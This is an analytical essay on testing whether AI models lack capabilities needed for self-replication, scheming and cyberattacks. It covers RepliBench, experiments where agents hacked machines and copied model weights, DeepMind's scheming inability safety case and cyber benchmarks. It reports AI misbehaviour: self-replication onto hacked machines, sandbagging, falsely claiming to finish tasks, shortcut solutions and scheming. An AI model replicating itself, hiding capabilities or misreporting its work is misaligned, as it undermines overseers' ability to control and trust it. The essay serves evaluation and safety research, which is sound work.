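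Later models improved rapidly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5 percent on them, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 percent. But if every capability on the list is necessary, a model that lacks one cannot replicate, even if its average score is high. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power but still struggled to run copies on new machines and keep access to them. AISI judged them unlikely to replicate in real conditions. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate. AISI's blog listed no newer RepliBench results through October 2026.

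### No outcome to test against

RepliBench scores the parts of replication separately and records no attempt at the whole. Consistency is the share of successes in which a capability was present, so evaluators can't calculate it if models never attempt full replication or always fail at it. Without successes, the data also can't contain a violation, meaning a success that lacked one of the four capabilities. RepliBench therefore assumes that these capabilities are necessary and cannot test that assumption. Past disasters can provide counterexamples for some other harms, but replication by AI agents has no comparable history.

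A test would need complete replications and a record of which capabilities each one used. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reports some complete replications. In its experiment, an agent had to gain control of a weakly defended machine, copy a model's weights and supporting software to it, and start the copy. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36, although it copied a Qwen model's weights because it had no access to its own.

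None of these successes involved buying computing power, passing an identity check or extracting well-protected weights, and none needed long-term persistence. In the longest chain, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to three further machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it. Passing an identity check, which every model had failed to do in RepliBench, was therefore not necessary for replication in this setting.

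The setting was easy, however. The researchers built each target with a single flaw and no further defences, equipped it to run a large model, and told the agent where to find it. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the internet would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. They didn't run the same models on RepliBench, so we can't tell from their results whether a model that fails a RepliBench test can still replicate.

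Their step-by-step records do allow one small test of necessity. When a larger Qwen model attacked the first target, 31 runs logged in to the machine, and all 30 runs that gained full control were among them. Logging in therefore had a consistency of 1.00 as a necessary condition for control. On a second target, 107 runs gained full control but only 90 logged in, so at least 17 gained control another way and consistency was at most 90/107, or 0.84. The second target had a different flaw that let runs gain control without logging in. An evaluator with only the first set of runs could easily have concluded that logging in was necessary.

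### Copying an agent without its weights

Obtaining the weights appears in both rows of the simplified tree, but whether it is necessary also depends on what counts as replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a full copy of itself, including its weights, code and the software needed to run them. Under this definition, copying the weights is necessary regardless of experimental results. The 29 successes of Claude Opus 4.6 wouldn't count, because it installed a different model.

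Besides model weights, an agent has a scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and keep working on a task, and written instructions that shape its goals and manner. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post from March 2026, points out that an agent may only have to copy the scaffold and instructions, since the copy can use the same model as the original by sending requests to the company that hosts it. The post discusses agents built with OpenClaw, a freely available scaffold. About 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one such agent from another, whereas the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up roughly a terabyte.

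Access to a hosted model then substitutes for obtaining the weights. Black and colleagues already considered this case, which they called "API only", after the interface through which software sends requests to a hosted model. Because RepliBench scores obtaining the weights separately, an evaluator can leave that part out and use the other three parts to assess this kind of replication.

This substitute leaves the copies dependent on a company that can cut them off. *Personality Self-Replicators* compares the danger to computer viruses and considers it less severe than models escaping with their own weights. If the harm is replication that no company can switch off, access to a hosted model may not be an adequate substitute. But an agent might switch to a model that anyone can download. In *persona self replication experiment*, an April 2026 forum post, a persona (the character a model adopts)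 directed its own recreation in Llama 3.3 70B, a very different model from the one it began in.

A model may even be able to reproduce without copying any existing weights. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) lists five ways a language model could reproduce. One is to copy the weight file, while others train a new model from material that its parent produces. Hintze tried one of these other ways with models of up to about 1.2 million parameters, in a sandbox that prevented offspring from copying their parent's file. In each of three generations, between 14 and 15 of the 20 offspring received an exact copy of the inherited text. This works like a removal test. Replication continued with weight-copying blocked, so weight-copying was not necessary for these models.

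The result doesn't carry over to large models today. Hintze concludes that it is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model to reproduce by teaching its offspring. The developer of a current model can therefore leave that branch out of the tree in its safety argument for now, but would have to check again as training becomes cheaper.

### Either-or conditions

An evaluator who finds a substitute can rescue the original claim by widening it. "Copying the weights is necessary" becomes "copying the weights or having access to a hosted model is necessary". In the fault tree, this amounts to treating the whole OR branch as one condition. Each addition makes the claim less useful, however. In this example with invented numbers, 20 of 100 attempts at replication succeed:

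| Claimed necessary condition (constructed) | Runs that meet it | Successes that meet it | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the weights | 30 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Copies the weights or uses a hosted model | 70 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Copies the weights, uses a hosted model or trains a successor | 92 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Consistency rises to a perfect score, but relevance falls to 0.10 because nearly every run now meets the condition. Only eight runs lack all three alternatives. All eight failed, but a sample this small is compatible with a true success rate as high as 31 percent.

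If we extend the list far enough, it amounts to "some way of producing a running copy", which is necessary for replication by definition. No experiment could refute that requirement, and it gives an evaluator nothing specific to test.

Lengthening the list also makes the claim harder to apply to a particular model. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of lacking each alternative, independently of the others. The chance that it lacks every alternative is 50 percent for a list of one, 25 percent for a list of two, and only about 3 percent for a list of five. An either-or claim is most useful when the list is short, evaluators can test every item on it, and they have some reason to believe nothing is missing. Adding whatever the latest counterexample used doesn't give them that reason.

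### When a failed test does not mean a missing capability

Even with the right fault tree, an inability argument depends on showing that the model lacks a required capability. A model may fail a task for other reasons, of which refusal is the easiest to recognise. One Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 attempts on Air and colleagues' first target. It succeeded nine times, which is 7 percent of all attempts and 19 percent of those it didn't refuse. The 7 percent rate describes how often the model succeeded under those prompts, but the 19 percent rate is a better guide to what it can do, because refusals were inconsistent and the researchers could often avoid them by presenting the task differently.

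Some refusals are less obvious. In RepliBench, AISI saw models claim to have finished a task without doing anything, skip parts that seemed ethically dubious, or stop early despite instructions to continue. Some stopped after noticing that they were in a simulation. A scoring program that checks only the final result records all of these as failures. SOCK's published pass counts don't separate refusals from failed attempts either. GPT-5 passed two of SOCK's five tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed all five, but this doesn't establish that GPT-5 lacked the other three capabilities.

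A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI confirmed that models can sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to escape automated monitoring. As of December 2025, AISI had not detected any model sandbagging in its ordinary tests.

Weak elicitation is a more common explanation. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave one model, and the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved setup reached a 25 percent success rate while generating about 13 percent as much text as the original setup needed. In 2026 AISI also reported that raising the usual limits on computing power changes how capable agents appear. Some late failures in Air and colleagues' experiment also had mundane causes, such as file transfers that timed out or an agent running out of room for its working history.

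Agents can also give up too soon. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, November 2026) studied two models on 41 tasks that ask an agent to exploit known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. The benchmark awards up to 16 points per task for intermediate and final results. Each run could last up to 2,000 turns, but under the original rules more than 90 percent of runs ended because the agent stopped, for example by declaring that further progress was impossible.

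Kang and colleagues then ran the models under a policy that told them to continue each time they stopped. The average score rose from 3.07 to 4.90 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. An evaluator who had accepted the agents' decisions to stop would have missed more than a third of the points each model scored under this policy.

The agents' own verdicts were also unreliable. After judging a result impossible, DeepSeek achieved it later in the same run in 10.6 percent of cases, and MiMo did so in 13.7 percent. The verdicts were still informative, since runs on the same tasks without them achieved those results about twice as often (21.8 percent for DeepSeek and 28.7 percent for MiMo). Part of that gap may come from the counting method, because runs with a verdict got credit only for results achieved after it, while other runs got credit for results at any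 time. Harder tasks may also have led to both the verdicts and the failures.

Kang and colleagues tested a remedy in which the agent had to record such verdicts in its notes as unproven, and restarted from those notes whenever it began stopping often. On the 21 tasks that a stronger model had already solved, MiMo's combined score over three runs was 67.0 percent with the remedy, 53.3 percent with simple encouragement to continue, and 32.4 percent under the original rules. DeepSeek averaged 6.65 points with the remedy and 5.95 with simple encouragement. Its average fell to 6.14 without the relabelling of verdicts and to 5.32 without the extra restarts, so both parts of the remedy mattered. The test covered only two models and one kind of hacking task, so the rates may not apply to replication. But the results show that an agent's statement that something can't be done is poor evidence of inability.

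### How many failures establish absence

Suppose that evaluators have dealt with refusals, tools and early stopping, and the model still fails. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026) uses a one-sided statistical test to decide whether the capability is absent. The evaluator chooses a success rate p<sub>0</sub> that would be too dangerous and starts by assuming that the model reaches it. If the model succeeds k times in n independent attempts, the evaluator calculates how likely k or fewer successes would be at a true rate of p<sub>0</sub>. The evaluator can conclude that the true rate is below p<sub>0</sub> only if that probability is low, for example at most 5 percent.

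With no successes, this gives the same bound as a record without violations, so ruling out a 1 percent success rate takes 299 failures in a row. If the model succeeds once, ruling out that rate takes 473 attempts in total. GPT-5 had no successes in 47 attempts on Air and colleagues' task, so its true success rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. Its successor GPT-5.4, released seven months later, succeeded in a third of its attempts.

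When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their test to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities relied on too few attempts to support the policy claims based on them. They also propose checking the evidence as it comes in, under rules set in advance, which reduces the number of attempts needed by up to 40 percent on average when the capability is absent.

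Testing many capabilities requires a further adjustment. A developer who tests 20 supposedly necessary capabilities, and bases the safety argument on whichever one the model seems to lack, has 20 chances of being misled. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose two corrections, one of which, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities. For 20 capabilities, that rate falls from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, and ruling out a 1 percent success rate takes 597 failures in a row instead of 299.

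Either-or claims don't need this correction. The developer has to show that the model lacks every alternative, so if the model has one, the developer reaches a false conclusion only if the test for that alternative misses it, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. Testing every alternative does take many attempts, though. Three alternatives with 299 attempts each require 897.

When successes are very rare, even the largest feasible number of attempts may not be enough. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) formally proves that below a certain success rate, which depends on the maximum number of runs available, a record with no harmful results cannot be informative evidence of safety. The proof assumes roughly independent runs. If a model instead recognises that it is being tested and follows a single strategy throughout, evaluators can learn only a limited amount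 from all its runs together, and adding more runs does not raise that limit.

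## A safety argument that rested on two required capabilities

There are no past disasters from replication by AI agents to check a theory against, but there are past cases of severe harm by people inside organisations. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) used those cases to test Google DeepMind's claim about which capabilities are necessary.

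In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming by its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model schemes when it covertly pursues misaligned goals, meaning goals its developers did not intend. According to Google DeepMind, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Stealth is the ability to act unnoticed, and situational awareness is the ability to use knowledge of itself and its circumstances. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for both and concluded that it lacked at least one. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google relied on this argument when it deployed the model or meant it only as research.

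### What happens if the first premise fails

Let H be severe harm by a misaligned model, A top human-level stealth and B basic situational awareness. The argument is then:

H ⇒ A and B

The model lacks A or lacks B

Therefore, the model cannot cause H

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But evaluators can test only the second by running the model, because the first is a claim about every way the harm could happen. If some route to severe harm doesn't require stealth, even proof that the model lacks stealth would not rule out that route.

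Suppose that someone is 70 percent confident in the first premise and 99 percent confident in the second, and that the two are independent. The chance that both are true is 0.70 × 0.99, or about 69 percent. Perfect tests would raise it only to 70 percent. There may be other reasons to think the model is safe, but better tests can add almost nothing to this argument.

The tests were fairly good by the standards of the field. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies on how well they measured what they claimed to measure. Google DeepMind's tests of situational awareness scored highest, although its stealth tests scored lower. Barrett and colleagues were more critical. They found that nine of the eleven awareness tests measured essentially the same ability, so they counted only about three distinct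 tests. They considered the results moderate evidence about performance on these tasks, but weak evidence that the model would lack the two capabilities in real use.

This disagreement concerns only the second premise. Uuk and colleagues did not test the first, because they took their list of capabilities from published threat models that treat those capabilities as necessary.

The first premise could also be partly right, which would change what the developer has to show:

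| Severe harm requires | The developer must show that the model lacks |
|---|---|
| **Both stealth and awareness** | Either one |
| **Awareness but not stealth** | Awareness |
| **At least one of the two** | Both |
| **Neither** | Something else, since these tests cannot rule out the harm |

Barrett and colleagues think that a model with only one of the two capabilities could still cause severe harm. They recommend that the developer show that the model lacks both, as in the third row.

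### How the reviewers looked for exceptions

The six members of the review team each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind beyond a clarification of the main claim at the start and an invitation to comment on a draft near the end. Each member read the safety case alone before the group discussed it, so that nobody's first impressions would influence the others. They also set out to show that the system was not safe, because people who write a safety case tend to notice evidence in its favour.

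The reviewers first worked out their own routes to severe harm and asked which capabilities each would require. In one, staff hand over more and more work to an AI system until nobody understands it well enough to stay in control. The reviewers judged that this route strictly requires only agency, the ability to act autonomously, and that the model need not be misaligned. In another, an employee mistakenly gives a model too much access, and a faulty change by a coding assistant causes a widespread outage. Stealth and situational awareness might make such harm easier, but the reviewers did not consider them necessary.

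These routes are thought experiments, and the people who devised them also judged how plausible they were. They suggest where exceptions might arise, but a defender can reasonably ask for a real example.

The reviewers also checked whether Google DeepMind's sources supported the first premise. The laboratory had described the need for situational awareness as expert consensus and cited two works. The first, a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra, supports the idea that deliberate scheming requires some awareness but does not establish how much. The second, by Ngo and colleagues, also discusses failures that require no situational awareness, including reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training rewards it. Three other sources addressed how much awareness is required but did not establish the level at which danger begins. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the literature supports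 at most the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

The stealth requirement had less support. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary workplace oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so an AI system under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people to succeed. The diagram of the argument lists threat modelling and examples as evidence for the premise "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The reviewers found no worked examples or formal threat modelling in the paper, only a short paragraph making the comparison. Since a weakly supported premise may still be true, they looked for counterexamples.

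### The CrowdStrike outage and the Knight Capital loss

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a computer-security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems around the world. Barrett and colleagues cite estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone.

Their other main example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm. According to the SEC (2013), the US financial regulator, the firm had left a defective function in its order-routing software since 2005. In the summer of 2012 it installed new code incorrectly, and on 1 August some customer orders triggered the old function. The software could no longer recognise when it had filled an order. In 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders to the market while trying to fill 212, and the firm eventually lost more than $460 million. Before trading opened that morning, an internal system had sent staff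 97 emails identifying an error, but the firm did not act on them.

Neither incident required stealth. According to the reviewers, what mattered was access to an important system and the failure of ordinary controls.

The safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. CrowdStrike's outage passes the financial threshold. Knight's loss was less than half that threshold, so it is not an exception under the reviewers' definition, although it illustrates how controls can fail.

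A defender can also object that both incidents were accidents, while the safety case is mainly about a model that covertly pursues its own goals. A careless employee is a poor stand-in for such a model, and controls that miss an honest mistake might still stop a deliberate attempt to cause harm.

This is a fair defence of the conclusion about scheming, but not of the premise as Google DeepMind worded it. That premise is that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, with no qualification about their intentions. At CrowdStrike they did cause severe harm, so the outage refutes the premise and removes one of the main supports for the stealth requirement. It does not show that a scheming model could manage without stealth, since neither incident involved such a model.

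The reviewers briefly mention a third case, in which a trader at the French bank Société Générale lost billions of euros on unauthorised bets. This case answers both objections, because the trader acted deliberately and the loss was far above $1 billion. But he hid what he was doing, so the case can't show that stealth is unnecessary. At most, it shows that stealth below the top human level can be enough, which is how the reviewers interpret it.

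Google DeepMind did not define "top human-level" precisely, so someone defending the requirement could reply that anyone who caused so much damage must have been that skilled. But if causing severe harm is itself proof of top-level stealth, the requirement is true by definition and no incident could count against it.

One clear exception refutes strict necessity, but not the claim that severe harm *rarely* happens without stealth. The safety case used both kinds of wording. According to its diagram, the model "could not" cause severe harm, while the abstract had the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable". Testing the weaker claim would require knowing what share of severe harms involved top-level stealth. The reviewers' cases can't provide that figure, because the team looked for exceptions and did not collect a representative sample of incidents.

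### What the deployment setting may supply

Google DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself. In use, a model also has instructions, software tools, access to other systems and sometimes a memory of earlier sessions, and it works with people. Barrett and colleagues argue that this setting may substitute for part of the capability a model lacks. For example, an employee might tell a model facts about its situation that it could not work out itself.

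How this affects the argument depends on what "situational awareness" means. If it means that the model can work out its situation unaided, the premise that it is necessary is false, because someone else can provide the information. If it means that the model and its setting together have the information, it may well be necessary, but testing the model alone can't show the other premise, that it is missing. To avoid both problems, the developer would have to define the capability for the whole deployed system and then test that system.

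Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, partly addresses this. It says that evaluators try to give models suitable supporting software and computing power, so that the evaluations also cover the systems people are likely to build with those models. This helps only if the tested system resembles the one in use. Barrett and colleagues therefore ask developers to describe the deployed system in detail, including who can use it and what it can access.

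### How the definition of harm decides the dispute

Google DeepMind's main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but most of the text covered only severe harm through scheming. The reviewers understood the broader wording to be intentional, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

Suppose that an AI model, with no intention to deceive anyone, had written the faulty CrowdStrike update. Whether the outage would count as an exception depends on the wording:

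| Harm the model supposedly cannot cause | Would the outage be an exception? | What the claim leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Any severe harm** | Yes | Nothing |
| **Severe harm through scheming** | No | Mistakes, misuse by people, and misaligned behaviour without scheming |
| **Severe harm through scheming to sabotage code, research or decisions** | No | All of the above, and scheming by other routes |

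Each narrower claim is easier to defend but rules out less. Barrett and colleagues advise Google DeepMind either to state the narrower scope in its main claim or to add arguments about the other routes. Narrowing is legitimate as long as nobody then treats the conclusion as covering severe harm in general, because if a model crashes a company's computers, the customers suffer the same losses whether it was scheming or made a mistake.

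Narrowing a claim of necessity to one kind of harm leaves other harms uncovered. Suppose, for example, that AI models cause 20 severe incidents, eight of which involve scheming. Top-level stealth is present in all eight and in two of the others. As a necessary condition for severe harm, stealth has a consistency of 10/20, or 0.50. For severe harm through scheming, its consistency is 8/8, or 1.00, but this narrower claim rests on only eight cases and does not cover the other 12 incidents.

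Raising the threshold for severity has a similar effect. In other work, Google DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. A defender could argue that even the CrowdStrike outage falls short of this. If severe harm means the permanent destruction of humanity, no past event can be a counterexample. But history can't support the claim either, because ordinary oversight has never had to stop a company's employees from deliberately causing such an event.

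Uuk and colleagues also explicitly narrow the outcome to loss of control in which an AI system seeks power and resists correction. They leave out passive loss of control, in which people delegate decisions until oversight becomes impractical. Passive loss of control closely resembles the route that Barrett and colleagues thought required neither stealth nor situational awareness. Strong evidence that models lack these capabilities would therefore be much more reassuring about the first kind of loss of control than about the second.

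Google has since narrowed its claim about stealth and situational awareness. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), it ties the claim to sabotage of code, research and decisions, the three threats it expects to be important. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, and Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. But Google called this research nascent and did not tie the results to explicit rules for accepting risk.

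Google's wider policy still depends on certain capabilities being necessary for severe harm. Its 2026 framework defines critical levels as the "minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause such harm. If a model reaches none of these levels, Google considers the risk acceptable because the model should lack the required capabilities. Google derives the levels from the main routes to harm that it can foresee, so they are minimal only for those routes. A model below every level could still cause severe harm by a route that Google did not foresee or did not consider a main one.

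## Cyberattack chains and the problem of which tasks a benchmark contains

For cyberattacks, Google can look for the main routes to harm in records of past attacks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, March 2025) explains how Google DeepMind turned such records into a benchmark.

A benchmark's tasks limit what it can show about necessity, because consistency covers only successes on those tasks. If no task allows a certain route to harm, that route can't produce a violation.

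### From recorded attacks to 50 challenges

Rodriguez and colleagues began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, across more than 20 countries. The attackers wanted help with tasks such as researching published software flaws, writing more persuasive fraudulent emails and picking out sensitive documents from large collections. From these records and databases of past incidents, the researchers chose seven typical attacks, favouring those that were common, damaging and likely to become easier with AI. The seven are phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting messages between two parties, exploiting flaws that nobody has yet reported, and two ways of injecting hostile commands or scripts into websites.

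Rodriguez and colleagues divided each attack into seven stages, following a model by the defence company Lockheed Martin. To find out which stages hold attackers back, they asked ten Google security experts what it would cost to repeat 13 high-impact attacks from 2010 onwards. The experts assumed the attacker had the median skill of Google's cyber staff and no AI tools. The researchers converted days of work into dollars and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10 percent of an attack's total cost.

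| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaponization** (preparing the malicious code or message) | 9 | 36% |
| **Reconnaissance** (studying the target) | 7 | 19% |
| **Actions on objectives** (such as stealing data) | 5 | 18% |
| **Exploitation** (using a flaw to get in) | 4 | 10% |
| **Delivery** | 4 | 8% |
| **Command and control** (directing the compromised machines) | 3 | 6% |
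| **Installation** | 2 | 3% |

A bottleneck in this sense is a stage that takes a lot of resources, but it isn't always a necessary one. An attacker may be able to replace it with something else, while a stage that takes few resources can be indispensable. The experts were estimating the resources needed for things people had already done without today's models, so AI help wasn't necessary for any of the 13 attacks. A model's lack of a skill protects only against attackers who would need the model for that skill. Google DeepMind's framework therefore measures how much AI could reduce the resources an attack takes.

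Rodriguez and colleagues tested models on the bottlenecks using 50 challenges from the testing company Pattern Labs, which had kept them private so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training. In each challenge, the model must use hacking skills to find a hidden piece of text called a flag.

### Results in 2025 and since

The model they tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, could issue 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50: both of the trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. The success rate varied widely between the groups of skills that the bottleneck stages require:

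| Skill | Success rate | Count that fits |
|---|---|---|
| **Operational security** (staying hidden) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| **Malware development** | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| **Information gathering and reconnaissance** | 11% | 1 of 9 |
| **Vulnerability exploitation** | 6% | 1 of 16 |

Rodriguez and colleagues report only the success rates. If each challenge belongs to one group, only the counts in the last column match all four rates and add up to 11 successes in 50 challenges. Three of the four groups therefore had three successes or fewer, far too few to test whether a capability is necessary.

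The model often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations of a generic approach. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

That conclusion is about a model from early 2025. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in a set of the same size, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. The 11 can't be compared directly with the earlier 1, because Google now allows between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counts it as solved if one attempt succeeds. Although Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all the hard challenges, it solved none of the 13 more realistic ones Google had prepared, each of which simulates a whole attack from start to finish.

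Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), published in February, reports that cyber capability increased further but remained below the critical level. It gives no challenge counts. Google DeepMind's web page for Gemini 4 lists cyber results only from other benchmarks. On one of these, ExploitGym, Google DeepMind reports scores of 54.8 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 42.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These scores can't be compared with the 2025 figures.

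### How the choice of tasks can hide violations

Designers often write a task to require one particular skill. Each of the 50 challenges targets at least one bottleneck skill, so a success will usually involve that skill, much as Shao and colleagues' agents could not finish without the hidden value. Two of the 11 hard challenges that Gemini 3 Pro solved may be exceptions, because the model found a shortcut on each that the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, judged that the model could probably have solved both challenges the intended way, and counted them as solved.

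Counting the two shortcut solutions as successes makes sense for measuring what the model can do, but in a test of necessity they could be violations. When evaluators record whether the model used the intended skill, the skill's consistency is 9/11, or 0.82, if both shortcuts avoided it and the other nine solutions used it. If the designers then repaired the two challenges, consistency could return to 1.00 even if attackers could still break into real networks in the same ways as before.

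Basing tasks on recorded attacks makes them more realistic, but limits the benchmark to what people have already done. Human attackers found the 13 attacks with cost estimates worth carrying out, and investigators later discovered and described them. A method that would take a person ten years of tedious work will not appear among them, even if an AI agent could finish it in a day. Rodriguez and colleagues expect AI to change the cost of each stage and attackers to adapt, so they plan to keep updating the benchmark.

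Results from a small set of historical cases can also depend heavily on a single case. Across the case studies, actions on objectives cost $525,000 on average. Without the 2020 SolarWinds espionage attack, the average falls to $16,500.

Near-copies of a task distort the results in another way. Imagine a benchmark on which agents succeed 40 times, and evaluators want to know whether a working exploit is necessary. Thirty of the successes come from 30 versions of the same web-server task, and every one of them uses an exploit. The other ten come from ten quite different tasks, and four of these do not use one. Consistency is 36/40, or 0.90. If the 30 versions count as a single task, it is 7/11, or 0.64. Changing the server's name 29 times produced 29 more successes but almost no new information about other ways in. (Repeated runs and closely related models can inflate a sample in the same way.)

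Some attack routes are missing from benchmarks because they make poor tests. If every model can log in with a default password, the task does not distinguish a strong model from a weak one, and a designer has good reason to drop the task. Other easy routes are hard to stage. Rodriguez and colleagues describe phishing as a top way for attackers to get in, but the three types of challenge they list are exploiting vulnerabilities, evading detection and attacking simulated networks. None of these requires the model to fool a real person. Google later said its newer challenges expand coverage to all seven typical attacks, which implies the original 50 challenges did not cover them all.

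Benchmarks also tend to lose their easy tasks over time. When testing Gemini 3 Pro, Google concentrated on the 12 hardest challenges and retired several other cyber evaluations because they added little information. This is an efficient way to track frontier progress. But attackers have no reason to prefer difficult routes, and success without advanced skills is most likely on the easy ones.

### Choosing cases by their success

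The 13 historical attacks all succeeded to some degree, and Rodriguez and colleagues chose them for their high impact. Social scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable and usually warn against it. One reason, according to *Selection Bias in Comparative Politics*, is that a researcher who looks only at high-growth countries, for example, can easily conclude that anything those countries have in common causes growth.

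Dion (1998), in *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study*, defended selecting cases by their outcome when the hypothesis is that a condition is necessary. Only a success can violate that hypothesis, so a researcher should look for violations among the successes. Under strict coding, the 200 constructed attempts on a company network included 40 successes, 38 of them with a working exploit. An evaluator who saw only those 40 runs would still calculate the correct consistency of 0.95.

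But the same evaluator could not tell whether the condition was trivial, because the successes would look the same however many failed runs also had a working exploit. In the original example, 62 of the 160 failed runs had one, and the relevance of necessity was 0.62. If all 160 had one, it would be 2/162, or 0.01. In *The Methodology of Necessary Conditions* (2000), the political scientists Braumoeller and Goertz therefore treat triviality as a separate question, which researchers can answer only by also examining cases where the outcome did not occur.

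The data on the 13 attacks has the same gap. Even if all of them included reconnaissance, we would still need to know how many failed attacks also began with it.

Selecting by success is also safe only if a successful attack's chance of being selected does not depend on whether it used the capability. Suppose that 100 attacks succeed, 80 with custom malware and 20 with nothing but stolen logins. Malware leaves traces, so investigators discover half of the first group and only a tenth of the second. Their records contain 40 attacks with malware and two without. The recorded consistency is 40/42, or 0.95, although the true figure is 0.80. Collecting more attacks in the same way would not correct the error, because investigators would keep missing most of the attacks that succeed without malware.

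### Estimating how often an unseen route will occur

The routes in a sample of successes give some information about how much the sample is missing, even though no one can list the missing routes. If nearly every success used one of a few familiar routes, the next success is unlikely to use a new one. If many routes appeared only once, the sample probably missed others.

Alan Turing and his fellow codebreaker I. J. Good turned this reasoning into an estimate, now known as the Good-Turing estimate. Let n be the number of successes and N<sub>1</sub> the number of routes that occurred exactly once:

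Probability that the next success uses an unseen route ≈ N<sub>1</sub> / n

In this constructed example, agents break into a network 40 times, each time independently:

| Route | Successes |
|---|---|
| Exploit against the web server | 16 |
| Reused employee password | 9 |
| Badly configured file storage | 5 |
| Two other routes, each seen twice | 4 |
| Six other routes, each seen once | 6 |
| **Total** | 40 |

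The chance that the next success uses a new route is about 6/40, or 15 percent. This estimate treats one of the 40 successes, chosen at random, as the next one. Its route is new if none of the other 39 used it, which is true of six of the 40.

The same argument works in general. If route r accounts for a share p<sub>r</sub> of all successes, the average value of the estimate is:

Σ p<sub>r</sub>(1 − p<sub>r</sub>)<sup>n−1</sup>

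Each term is the chance that a success uses route r, multiplied by the chance that none of the n − 1 other successes uses it. The sum is therefore exactly the average probability that the next success uses a new route after n − 1 successes, which is nearly the same as after n.

The estimate is rough in a sample this small. Two fewer routes seen only once would lower it to 10 percent, and two more would raise it to 20 percent. It also gives only the combined probability of all unseen routes, so the 15 percent could be one fairly common route that the sample missed by chance, or a hundred rare ones.

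It depends on several assumptions:

- The successes are independent. If one agent tells the others how it got in, its route will appear more often than it should, and the estimate will be too low.
- Future attackers choose routes with the same frequencies as the tested agents. A new model or tool can change those frequencies, and so can a defence that blocks the most popular route.
- The test allows the routes that exist in the real world. On a task with only one possible solution, all 40 successes would use it and the estimate would be 0 percent, because the designers had removed every alternative.
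- Evaluators decide what counts as a separate route before they see the results. If they treat a password found in an email and one found in a spreadsheet as different routes, more routes will appear only once and the estimate will probably rise.

An unseen route may require the same capability as the familiar ones, so it is not necessarily a violation. The 15 percent estimate for unseen routes is therefore compatible with a lower violation rate. If the capability was present in all 40 successes, the 95 percent upper bound on the violation rate is about 7 percent. The six routes seen once all involved the capability, which is some evidence that other rare routes do too.

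Both figures describe attackers who behave like the tested agents. An agent usually stops after its first success, so the data show the route it tried first but not what it would have done if that route had failed. An attacker whose model can't write exploits will look for a way in that doesn't need one. The attacker could use such a route even if it is rare or absent among the 40 successes.

### Weighting the tasks and opening them up

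One remedy for a lopsided benchmark is to weight its results by how often each kind of attack occurs. Let c<sub>r</sub> be the consistency among successes on tasks of type r, and w<sub>r</sub> that type's share of successful attacks in the real world:

Weighted consistency = Σ w<sub>r</sub>c<sub>r</sub>

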